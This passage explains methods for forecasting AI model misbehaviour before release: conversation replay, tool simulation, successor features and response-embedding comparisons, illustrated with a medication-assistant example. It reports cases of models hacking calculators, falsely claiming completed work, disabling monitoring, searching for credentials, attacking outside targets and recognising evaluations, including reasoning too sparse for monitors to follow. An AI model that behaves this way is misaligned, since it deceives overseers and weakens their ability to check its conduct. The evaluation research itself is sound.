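The team made both corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed an error that had weakened the difficult-prompts method. The other fixed GPT-5.2's figure for fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7. The typo had made the previous rate look like a worse guide than it was. Both corrections made replay compare less favorably, and the researchers warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation.

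Williams and colleagues stress that replay was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but the comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in these categories and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change this much. In the nine steadier categories, the previous rate was more accurate in six. At this level of accuracy, replay might sensibly be used to pick out categories for closer testing.

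There was less evidence about how well the search finds new kinds of misbehaviour, because the researchers knew of only one important new kind in this period. This was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their automated audit would have found it before release. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4. Their sample was large enough to reveal anything more frequent than about 3 cases per 100,000, assuming the audit catches whatever occurs ten times.

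### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations and 5.4→5.4 for its rate on its own. Then

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / 5.4→5.4) × (5.4→5.4 / 5.4→5.2)

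The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, live and replayed, so it measures the effect of the replay environment. The second keeps the model and the environment fixed and changes only the conversations. The factors multiply, so if replaying halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it, the forecast would be correct by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live product's, and have since fixed the mismatch. OpenAI calls this good news, because software is easier to improve than the match between past and future conversations. That seems fair for chat,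 but less so for agents, whose environment is much harder to copy.

Neither factor is available before release, but a developer can replay the *old* model on its own conversations and compare the result with what the model really did. Suppose the old medication assistant's replay shows 1.0% violations where the logs show 2.0%, and the new assistant's replay shows 0.64%. The replay seems to miss half of the violations, but the ratio of the new replay rate to the old one is 0.64, and multiplying it by the logged 2.0% gives the correct 1.28%. This works only if the environment distorts both models' violation rates in the same proportion. For example, a broken browser tool would hide calculator hacking in a model prone to it but wouldn't change the measured rate for a model that never does it.

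Older conversations also make worse prefixes. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers used conversations from a long period and now think recent ones would have been better.

### Whether the model notices

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replay should reduce this problem because the prompts come from real conversations. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored, which they call *metagaming*.

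| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Models could often recognize the tests by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. They were slightly less likely to take a replayed conversation for a test than a real one. In a forum discussion of Williams and colleagues, one commenter attributes this difference to tool errors, which make models question their environment and are rarer in a replay without simulated tools.

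However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this experiment. In a forecast, the new model reads a history that another model wrote and might detect that the style isn't its own. The experiment doesn't test whether this happens.

### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. A new model with access to live systems can delete real files during the test, but without tools it can't do the task. OpenAI's solution was to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.5 replaying GPT-5.4's work.

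The simulator could read the original session, so that a repeated command got the same result, including any temporary failure. It could also run harmless commands on a copy of the code from the time of the session, look up how tools had responded in other sessions, and use network services with read-only access. The original session is least helpful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, and forecasts matter most in those cases.

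As a test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a further check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, and its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the real sessions.

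The 49.5% depends on the judge as much as on the simulator. The researchers had tuned both against each other for eight rounds, and a better judge might still find differences. In later tests with newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated sessions won about 42% of the time. A simulated session can also look normal but be wrong, for example if the simulated server accepts a password that the real server would have refused.

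### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI still uses replay in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the card for GPT-5.6, it compared replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which removes the errors common to both replays. From this, OpenAI predicted that the new model would make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and conceal uncertainty 10% less. The check on the old model again gave a median error of 1.5 times. But OpenAI had changed the procedure so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly check that card's forecasts against what happened. A developer who wants a record of accuracy would have to keep running the old version of the procedure alongside the new one.

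OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used in Codex inside the company, would more often take *severity-3* actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI then monitored real internal use and found increases of similar size. This is one of the few successful checks on agents, but some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so they were closer to the new model's real use than replayed sessions usually would be.

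OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a forecast for the next model. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73, though with so few cases the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

This result calls for caution because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But this check can only remove tasks where a model wrote down its suspicions. The news site Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did, so the true rate of awareness may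 be higher.

The same habit could lower the count of violations. The monitor that assigns the flags reads the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was often shorter and contained less of the evidence a monitor needs. Some of the drop in flags may therefore come from violations the monitor could no longer detect. This is probably a bigger problem for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without the reasoning, than for severe actions like deleting data, which leaves a trace regardless of the reasoning.

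### Replay by outsiders

Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use public ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations, and published a million of them as WildChat. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a category 63.9% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

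The average combines very different results for different kinds of behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks than in the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when few people used chatbots that way. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid the sensitive questions that matter most in the medication example.

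Graders outside the company usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Companies can't share their users' conversations with each other, but a public dataset allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. The WildChat results might reflect a general tendency that also appears in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score might mostly reflect ordinary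 faults such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

An auditor would need access to the unreleased model to do any of this before release. WildChat seems good enough for finding which chat harms deserve attention, but the auditor would need the developer's own conversations to certify that a harm's rate is below a limit.

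### Learning the environment from logs

When nobody can reconstruct an agent's tools, another option is to learn from old sessions how the environment responds. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* does this with a *diffusion model*, the kind of system behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. The method works like this for an agent that shops online:

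1. Convert each web page in the logs into a list of numbers.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce the next page's numbers from the session so far and the agent's latest action.
3. Let the new agent choose an action, generate the next page, and repeat until the simulated session ends.
4. Predict the reward at each step with another trained model, and average the totals over many sessions.

Converting pages into numbers carries the same risk as matching responses by meaning, so the researchers train the conversion together with the simulator to give different numbers to pages that lead to different results.

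The simulator chooses the next page o′ after history s and action y according to three factors:

probability of o′ ∝ p(o′|s) × p(y|o′,s)^ω × C(o′)^η

The first factor is larger for pages that were common at this point in the logs, and the second is larger for pages that fit the action just taken. The third, C, is larger for pages where the logged sessions continued with actions the new agent would also be likely to choose. The exponents ω and η set the weight of the second factor and C.

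C is questionable because a real shop's next page depends on what the agent has done, not on what it will do afterwards. If C used the full ratio π1/π0 for future actions, it would average exactly 1 for every page and drop out. The method leaves out π0 because the logs may come from unknown agents, so C remains and makes the simulation more likely to produce pages where the new agent is confident. An agent that causes harm when it is confused might then look safer than it is.

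The researchers tested the simulator on four sets of agent tasks. They created versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then checked whether the simulator ranked the versions correctly. Its rank correlation with real results averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and was never below 0.67. Ordinary importance sampling averaged −0.61 and self-normalised importance sampling averaged 0.48. The importance weights ranged over as many as 30 orders of magnitude.

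Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions, and the interval for the weakest comparison ran from −0.91 to 1. Ranking agents by how randomly they act is also easier than telling two competent agents apart. Removing C lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30 on the shopping task, so C helps with ranking, whatever its effect on the simulated world. The method can't yet estimate a harm rate, because the experiments measured task success and the researchers don't claim that the absolute values are right.

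### Replaying a change of specification

Deployment Simulation tested new models, not revised specifications. GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2 in many ways besides the rules OpenAI trained it to follow, so the results don't isolate the effect of any rule change. The graders also applied the same standard to every model, so the study changed π but kept h fixed. A revised specification usually changes both.

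Testing a revision by replaying conversations would require two versions of the assistant that differ only in their specification. The cleanest way to get them is to train two copies of the same model, one on each text. An easier way is to put the new rules into the old model's instructions, but this shows only how the model behaves when it reads the rules, not how it would behave after being trained on them. Instructions alone can have a large effect. In UK AI Security Institute tests reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of simulated hacking exercises when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

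Both versions of the model should answer the same questions in the same environment, and the grader should apply both standards to every response. One replay per version gives a harm rate for each version under each standard, which is enough to separate the effect of changing the standard from the effect of the model's changed behaviour.

Comparing the revised assistant's replay with a replay of the old assistant removes the part of the error that the two share. If logged responses replaced the old assistant's replay, any flaw in the environment would look like an effect of the revision. Forecast error can be nearly as large as the effect being measured. The medication revision lowers the rate under the new standard from 2.0% to 1.28%, a factor of 1.56, and OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 1.28% could mean a rate anywhere from 0.85% to 1.92%.

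With 10,000 questions, the estimated improvement of 0.72 points has a standard error of about 0.18 points. Using the same questions for both assistants barely reduces this error, because most of the noise comes from whether a particular response is a violation. Unlike a log, however, a replay can include many new responses to each question. Ten responses per question would cut the standard error of the new assistant's rate from 0.11 points to about 0.04, but would require ten times as much grading. The reduction would be smaller if a few unusual questions caused most of the violations.

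If the prefixes include the old rules in their system prompts, those rules must also be replaced with the new ones. The old model's answers are harder to replace because the user's next message responds to them. Reporting results for opening questions separately would give at least one figure that those answers can't affect.

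## Describing a policy by its features

A replay measures one model under one standard, so if the standard changes again, someone has to grade all the responses again. An evaluator who expects several revisions can instead measure how often the assistant gives each kind of response, then work out how harmful each kind is under each standard. In the medication example, the old assistant's shares of answers to routine questions, detailed answers to sensitive questions and cautious answers to sensitive questions are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying these same shares by the violation rates under each standard and adding the results gives an overall violation rate of 0.73% under the old standard and 2.0% under the new one.

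### Successor features

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Dayan's 1993 *successor representation*, a table of how often an agent in one state can expect to visit every other state. Most real environments have too many states for such a table, so *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaced the states with features.

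Let φ(x,y) be a list of features of a response and its context, and let w be a list of weights, one per feature. The method assumes that harm is a weighted sum of the features:

h(x,y) = φ(x,y)·w = Σk φk(x,y) wk

The expected harm over a whole conversation is then

V(π,h) = E[Σt φ(xt,yt)·w] = E[Σt φ(xt,yt)]·w = ψ·w

The weights come out of the average because they are the same at every step. The list ψ, which gives the average total of each feature under the policy, is the policy's *successor features*. (Barreto and colleagues also shrink later steps by a discount factor. A late violation in a short conversation is as bad as an early one, so the formula here leaves the factor out.)

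As long as users and the environment stay the same, ψ depends only on behaviour and w only on the standard. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a business whose production is stable while its prices vary, so that a change in prices only requires a new w. The medication revision changes both lists, with each kind of case as a feature and its violation rate as the weight:

| | Old weights (0.2%, 10%, 1%) | New weights (1%, 20%, 2%) |
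|---|---|---|
| Old policy (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.73% | 2.0% |
| New policy (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) | 0.37% | 1.28% |

The formula also explains why the order mattered when the first section divided the rise from 0.73% to 1.28% between behaviour and standard:

ψ1·w1 − ψ0·w0 = ψ0·(w1 − w0) + (ψ1 − ψ0)·w0 + (ψ1 − ψ0)·(w1 − w0)

In percentage points, the three terms are 1.27, −0.36 and −0.36. The third arises because the new assistant gives fewer detailed answers and the revision made those answers count for much more. It belongs to neither change alone, so if the changes are calculated one at a time, it is included in the effect of the second.

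The same approach works for longer conversations, such as the earlier example in which 60% of detailed answers and 30% of cautious ones led to a second sensitive question. Under the new policy, a conversation that starts with a detailed answer contains an average of 1.06 detailed answers and 0.54 cautious ones. A conversation that starts with a cautious answer contains an average of 0.03 detailed answers and 1.27 cautious ones. Applying the new weights to these counts gives 22.3% and 3.1%, the same as fitted Q evaluation. The evaluator can also apply the old weights, which give 11.1% and 1.6%, without repeating the fitting.

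Like the harm rate, each entry of ψ is an average over the policy's behaviour. An evaluator can therefore estimate the entries by reweighting logs, by fitted Q evaluation or by replay, using the features in place of the harm.

Experts still have to grade cases under the new standard to estimate the weights. If they grade 500 cases of each kind, the new policy's estimated harm rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from routine questions, which make up 90% of conversations but only a third of the graded cases. The estimated improvement over the old policy has a standard error of only 0.08 points, because both policies face the same share of routine questions, so any error in that weight cancels. The 1,500 grades would therefore be enough to show that the new assistant is safer, but too few to show that its harm rate is below 1.5%. Both standard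 errors assume that the shares are exact and that the new assistant's detailed answers are as risky as the old one's.

### When harm is not a weighted sum

Barreto and colleagues call the linear form "not restrictive" because a designer can choose any features, including the reward itself. This is true mathematically, but it doesn't help much after the specification is revised, because someone who didn't foresee the new standard probably didn't record the feature it depends on.

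For example, suppose the new standard forbids detailed answers to sensitive questions from users under 18, and these users ask a tenth of all sensitive questions. Sensitive questions from minors then make up 1% of all conversations. One assistant could give its detailed answers only to adults and another only to minors, and both would have the vector (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). The first would never break the rule, while the second would break it in 1% of conversations. Because their vectors are equal, any set of weights would give both assistants the same estimated harm rate. Adding age to the features would distinguish them, if the log records it.

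You can't always tell from the average count of each action whether an agent broke a rule against a sequence of actions, even when the log records every action. Suppose an agent may delete a backup or the original file, but not both in the same session. One agent deletes only the backup in half of its sessions and only the original in the other half. Another deletes both in half of its sessions and neither in the rest. Both agents average 0.5 backup deletions and 0.5 original deletions per session, but only the second breaks the rule.

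*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that better weights can't always solve this kind of problem. For some tasks in some environments, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action can express what the designer wants. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does, but they assume a finite environment that the designer knows exactly. The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the situation. For example, if the log shows whether the other copy still existed when the agent deleted the original or the backup, the forbidden act of deleting both becomes an ordinary feature.

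Thresholds are a problem because ψ contains averages, which don't show how often answers exceed a limit. Suppose a feature scores the risk of each answer from 0 to 100, and a standard forbids answers above 70. An assistant whose answers all score 10 never violates the standard, while one that scores 100 on a tenth of its answers and 0 on the rest has the same average but violates it 10% of the time. Recording the share of answers in each band of ten points would distinguish the two assistants. But if a later revision moved the threshold to 65, which falls inside a band, the evaluator would have to go back to the individual scores.

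*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) tested how much a non-linear reward matters. The experiment trained agents on rewards that a weighted sum could approximate with varying accuracy, using 300 tasks at each level of accuracy. When the mean error of the approximation was 0.125, agents that used successor features earned about as much reward as agents using a method designed for general rewards. When it was 1.625, they earned less than half as much. The experiment measured how well agents learned, so the errors in an evaluation could be larger or smaller. An evaluator can check the weighted-sum assumption more directly by fitting the weights to some graded cases and comparing the predictions with the grades of other cases, including a few from the new policy.

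### Predicting results from other policies

A description of a policy can also be used without weights. An evaluator who knows how well several other policies performed can fit a regression that predicts results from descriptions. This approach developed in robotics, where tests take scarce time on real machines.

An earlier method (Konyushkova and colleagues, 2021) describes each policy by listing the actions it chooses in the same set of recorded situations. The method assumes that policies which act alike in these situations behave alike overall. *π2vec* (Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which two policies that act at random produce very different lists, although their behaviour does not meaningfully differ. Comparing the exact words of two assistants would have a similar flaw.

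π2vec therefore describes a policy by its effects on the environment:

1. A pretrained vision model converts each recorded camera image into a list of numbers.
2. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the policy's successor features, using these numbers in place of the reward. The recordings come from other policies or human demonstrations, so the new policy never has to control the robot.
3. Averaging over a fixed set of recorded situations gives one vector per policy.
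4. A linear regression, fitted to policies with known results, predicts the new policy's performance from its vector.

On a real robot that had to insert a gear, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.62 for π2vec and −0.55 for the lists of actions. On a stacking task, the two methods were about equal, at 0.78 and 0.79. The choice of vision model made a large difference. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, worked best on the gear task, but its correlation on the stacking task was only 0.34. Scarpellini and colleagues recommend choosing the vision model by testing it on policies with known results.

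They also tried a version for cases where nobody knows any policy's results. They fitted weights w to the rewards in the recordings and predicted each policy's total reward as ψ·w. They then compared this method with ordinary fitted Q evaluation on one simulated assembly task, filmed from three positions. The table gives the average absolute errors, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies' actual results.

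| Camera | Rank correlation, fitted Q | Rank correlation, π2vec | Error, fitted Q | Error, π2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 8.31 |
| Right | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 2.12 |
| Top | −0.25 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

π2vec ranked the policies better from all three positions, though the correlations for fitted Q evaluation were very uncertain. Its predicted values were far worse. If a group of assistants had harm rates between 1% and 2%, an error of 8.31 would mean that the typical prediction was off by more than eight percentage points.

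Scarpellini and colleagues note that the rewards in this task were not a weighted sum of the image features. A bad fit can still produce a good ranking if it shifts every prediction by a similar amount. A good ranking is enough to decide which version to test first, but not to show that a version stays under a fixed limit.

In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) use π2vec to choose between policies in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to collect gold while avoiding hazards. They describe its predictions as a ranking signal, not an exact estimate of performance. At each stage, they trained the predictor only on policies that already existed. Testing a predictor on past releases requires the same precaution, because one trained on later models would look more accurate than it could have been at the time.

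Even with perfect weights, the old policy's ψ shows only how the old behaviour scores. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots whose goals changed after training. Each goal consisted of weights on forward movement, control effort and survival. The researchers left the trained policy as it was and used a second model to steer its actions towards the new goal. Across 12 combinations of environment and goal, steering improved the score in four, made no clear difference in five and lowered it in three. Nobody could have predicted the three failures from the new weights alone. All three involved the goal that emphasised speed, where the original policy was already close to its limit and steering made it unstable.

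### Comparing language models by their responses

For language models, it is often unclear which features to record. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, avoid the choice by comparing the models' responses to the same questions. Their method, called DKPS for short, needs no access to a model's internals:

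1. Ask each of n models the same m questions, r times each.
2. Convert every response into an embedding and average the r embeddings for each question. This gives each model a table X̄ with one row per question.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of models, Dij = (1/m)‖X̄i − X̄j‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences.
4. Use *multidimensional scaling*, which places the models as points in a space of a few dimensions so that the distances between points match D as closely as possible.
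5. Predict a new model's score from the scores of nearby models, or from a regression on the coordinates.

Only the other models, known as reference models, need scores. Nobody has to grade the new model's responses.

Suppose an embedding represents a detailed medication answer as (1, 0) and a cautious one as (0, 1). Over many answers to the same sensitive question, the old assistant averages (0.5, 0.5) and the new one averages (0.1, 0.9). A third assistant gives detailed answers 20% of the time, so it averages (0.2, 0.8), and its harm rate under the new standard is 1.46%. The new assistant is 0.14 away from the third assistant and 0.57 away from the old one, so the nearest-neighbour estimate of its harm rate is 1.46%. A straight line through the old and third assistants gives 1.28%, which is correct because harm in this example rises linearly with the share of detailed answers.

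A nearest-neighbour prediction always falls within the range of the reference scores, so this method will overstate the harm of a revised assistant that is safer than every earlier version. It will also understate the harm of one that is worse than all of them, which is the more dangerous error.

Helm and colleagues tested the method on toxicity and bias in 58 models, some of which were fine-tuned or merged versions of others. They measured toxicity by giving each model prompts from a public dataset and averaging the scores that a hate-speech classifier gave its responses. For bias, they used another dataset and another classifier. They then hid one model's score at a time and tried to predict it from the average score of all the other models, the average score of its direct relatives, or the score of its nearest neighbour in the DKPS. Given enough prompts, the nearest neighbour's score was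 the most accurate predictor for both measures.

This suggests that a model's responses contain information about its toxicity that its family tree doesn't. However, the prompts used to place the models came from the same datasets as the ones used to score them, so the experiment doesn't show that responses to ordinary questions can predict toxicity in unusual situations.

### Which questions to ask

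The choice of questions had a large effect in another of the researchers' experiments. They fine-tuned 50 versions of a small Llama model on questions and answers from Yahoo. For half of the versions, the training data included at least some material about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive information. The rest were trained without any. The task was to tell the two groups apart by their responses.

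Ten questions about politics and government worked about as well as 50 on unrelated topics. With ten relevant questions, the models' positions also correlated with how much political material they had seen (Kendall's rank correlation of 0.42), compared with a correlation of 0.08 for ten unrelated questions, which could easily be chance. In the medication example, questions about taking tablets with food would probably reveal very little about a change that affects only dangerous doses.

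In a third experiment, which resembled a change of instructions, the researchers created 550 versions of one model, each with a different sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher added before every question. Half of the sentences described his work in statistics and half his involvement in eugenics. They then predicted how often each version would answer yes when asked whether Fisher was great, using the versions' responses to up to 100 other questions about him. Asking more questions improved the predictions regardless of the number of versions, but adding versions made little difference when there were few questions.

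Repeated responses matter too, because a model can answer the same question in different ways. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which the estimated positions approach the true ones. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, add bounds for finite samples. The main term in their bound on the error in the matrix used for scaling is proportional to

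n / √(mr)

Doubling the number of models therefore requires about four times as many responses from each model to keep this term the same. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, one response to that question is enough.

### Using stored responses

Developers often keep the responses of models they have already tested. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, used such records to predict scores on four benchmarks, with up to 95 models per benchmark. Each new model answered a few questions, and a regression on its DKPS coordinates predicted its score on the full benchmark. The researchers excluded all models from the new model's family, which made the test harder than many real uses.

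The table compares the average errors with those from simply grading the few answers. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Medical exam, graded | Medical exam, predicted | Mathematics, graded | Mathematics, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.117 | 0.353 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| 16 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| 64 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

Prediction helped most when there were very few questions. Even then, part of the advantage came from knowing roughly how well models do in general. Guessing the average score for the new model gave an error of 0.131 on the medical exam, not much worse than the 0.117 from one question. With 64 mathematics questions, grading the answers was clearly better. In most cases, a weighted average of the two estimates, which relied more on the grades as the number of questions grew, roughly matched or beat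 the better one.

These errors are large compared with the harm rates in the medication example. An error of 0.039 is 3.9 percentage points, about three times the new assistant's harm rate. Harm rates usually differ less between models than exam scores do, so errors in estimating them might be smaller too, but the study didn't test outcomes this rare.

With few questions, an unlucky selection could make the predictions much worse, so the researchers drew many random sets and chose the one whose DKPS coordinates best explained the reference models' known scores. On a mathematics test with eight questions, this set gave a smaller error on new models than the average random set. A developer can make the selection before running the new model because it uses only stored responses. However, it favours questions that separated past models, and a new kind of fault may not show up on any of them.

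Models in real use rarely receive the same questions. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extend the method to this case by comparing responses to similar questions as well as identical ones. The similarity between models i and j is

Aij = Σ kQ(q,q′) kR(yi,yj′) / Σ kQ(q,q′)

The sums cover every pair of a question q that model i answered and a question q′ that model j answered, and yi and yj′ are the responses. kQ and kR are larger when the questions and the responses, respectively, are more alike. The squared distance between the models is Aii + Ajj − 2Aij.

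The researchers tested this method on 18 tasks, giving each model its own random selection of questions. With one question per task, the method's average error was 0.137, compared with 0.171 for DKPS and 0.292 for grading the answers. With eight questions per task, grading had a lower average error than the method, 0.092 compared with 0.109. The method can also predict a model's score on a task it has never attempted, using its responses to other tasks. The tests removed data at random, whereas real gaps often depend on who developed a model and when it came out.

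Researchers have applied the same space to other problems, including performance guarantees for synthetic data in *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026).

### Rare harms and new standards

DKPS compares average responses, so it can easily miss something a model does rarely. In the earlier section's example, the new assistant omits the emergency number in 1% of conversations. Suppose that, along one direction of the embedding, a typical correct answer is at 0 and a typical faulty one is at 1. The fault then moves the average by only 0.01. If ordinary differences in wording have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the same direction, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.03, three times the shift. Making the shift twice the standard error would take about 3,600 answers. Anyone who read those answers would find about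 36 without the number, which is much stronger evidence than a small shift in an average.

An assistant with this fault could therefore be placed next to a safe one, and a nearest-neighbour method would predict that it was safe too. Helm and colleagues acknowledged in the 58-model paper that it is unclear what their theorems mean for properties that don't depend on average differences. They suggested comparing whole distributions of responses instead. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) defines models by these distributions, so two models count as different if their distributions differ on any question. In principle this includes rare faults, but the evaluator still has to collect enough responses for the fault to appear.

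Successor features avoid this problem if the missing emergency number is one of the recorded features. That feature then has its own entry in ψ, with a value of 0.01, and the standard can give it a large weight. An embedding has no such entry unless someone adds one.

When the standard changes, a regression fitted to old scores still predicts what the new assistant would score under the old standard. In the medication example, it predicts 0.37% instead of 1.28%. The regression can even rank the assistants wrongly. Suppose a later standard also treats unhelpful referrals as violations, which raises the violation rate of cautious answers to 30% and leaves the other new weights unchanged. The old assistant's harm rate would then be 3.4% and the new one's 3.8%, but a prediction based on scores from either earlier standard would rate the new assistant as less harmful.

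The method for tasks that a model has never attempted doesn't remove this difficulty, because it still requires other models' scores on the task. If the new standard is the task, someone has to regrade the reference models' stored responses before the method can predict anything. Regrading 2,000 responses from each of 58 models would take 116,000 grades. For a single new assistant, grading 10,000 of its own responses would be far less work and would measure its 1.28% harm rate to within about 0.2 points. Prediction makes more sense when a developer has hundreds of candidate versions and wants to choose a few to grade.

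## What would have happened in a particular case

Every estimate so far is an average over many conversations. The new medication policy lowers the harm rate from 2.0% to 1.28%, but that doesn't show whether it would have prevented harm to a particular person or hurt someone who was fine before. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that off-policy evaluation is usually used to estimate whether new patients will do better under a different treatment. Doctors and families also want to know whether a particular patient who died would have lived under that treatment.

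This section asks what would have happened to particular people, so suppose that the medication rates count people who come to harm rather than answers that break a rule. Among people who ask sensitive questions, 20% of those who get a detailed answer come to harm, compared with 2% of those who get a cautious one. Suppose too that the old assistant chose between the two kinds of answer at random, so no unrecorded cause affected both the answer and the harm. Replaying a conversation produces a new response, but it doesn't settle what would have happened to the person, who never reads that response.

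### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* describes how an outcome follows from its causes:

z = f(x, y, u)

Here x is the context, y is the response and z is what happens to the person. The last term, u, stands for all the unobserved circumstances that matter, such as whether the person would act on a stated dose. The function f involves no chance, so the same x, y and u always lead to the same z. The response doesn't affect u. Working out what would have happened takes three steps:

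1. Infer the circumstances u from what did happen.
2. Change the response and keep the circumstances the same.
3. Use f to predict the outcome.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who took one of two job offers and has since learned more about both companies. She can hold those facts fixed and imagine having accepted the other offer. Without those facts, she could only say how such jobs usually turn out.

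With two possible answers and two possible outcomes, people's circumstances can differ in only four ways that matter. Here are two models of the people who ask sensitive questions:

| Comes to harm after | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 2% | 0% |
| Only a detailed answer | 18% | 20% |
| Only a cautious answer | 0% | 2% |
| Neither answer | 80% | 78% |

In both models, 20% of people come to harm after a detailed answer and 2% after a cautious one. Each person gets only one answer, so nobody could tell the models apart using logs or trials, however large. But if someone came to harm after a cautious answer, a detailed answer would have prevented that harm in model B and not in model A.

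### Bounds on the share harmed

Let q be the share of people who come to harm after either answer. If everyone's answer changed from detailed to cautious, then

share newly harmed = 2% − q

share spared = 20% − q

The share q can't be negative, and it can't exceed 2% because everyone in it also belongs to the 2% who come to harm after a cautious answer. The share newly harmed is therefore between 0% and 2%, and the share spared is between 18% and 20%. The averages determine only the difference between these two shares, which is always 18 points.

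The same reasoning works for any pair of rates. If a is the harm rate after the old response and b the rate after the new one, then

max(0, b − a) ≤ share newly harmed ≤ min(b, 1 − a)

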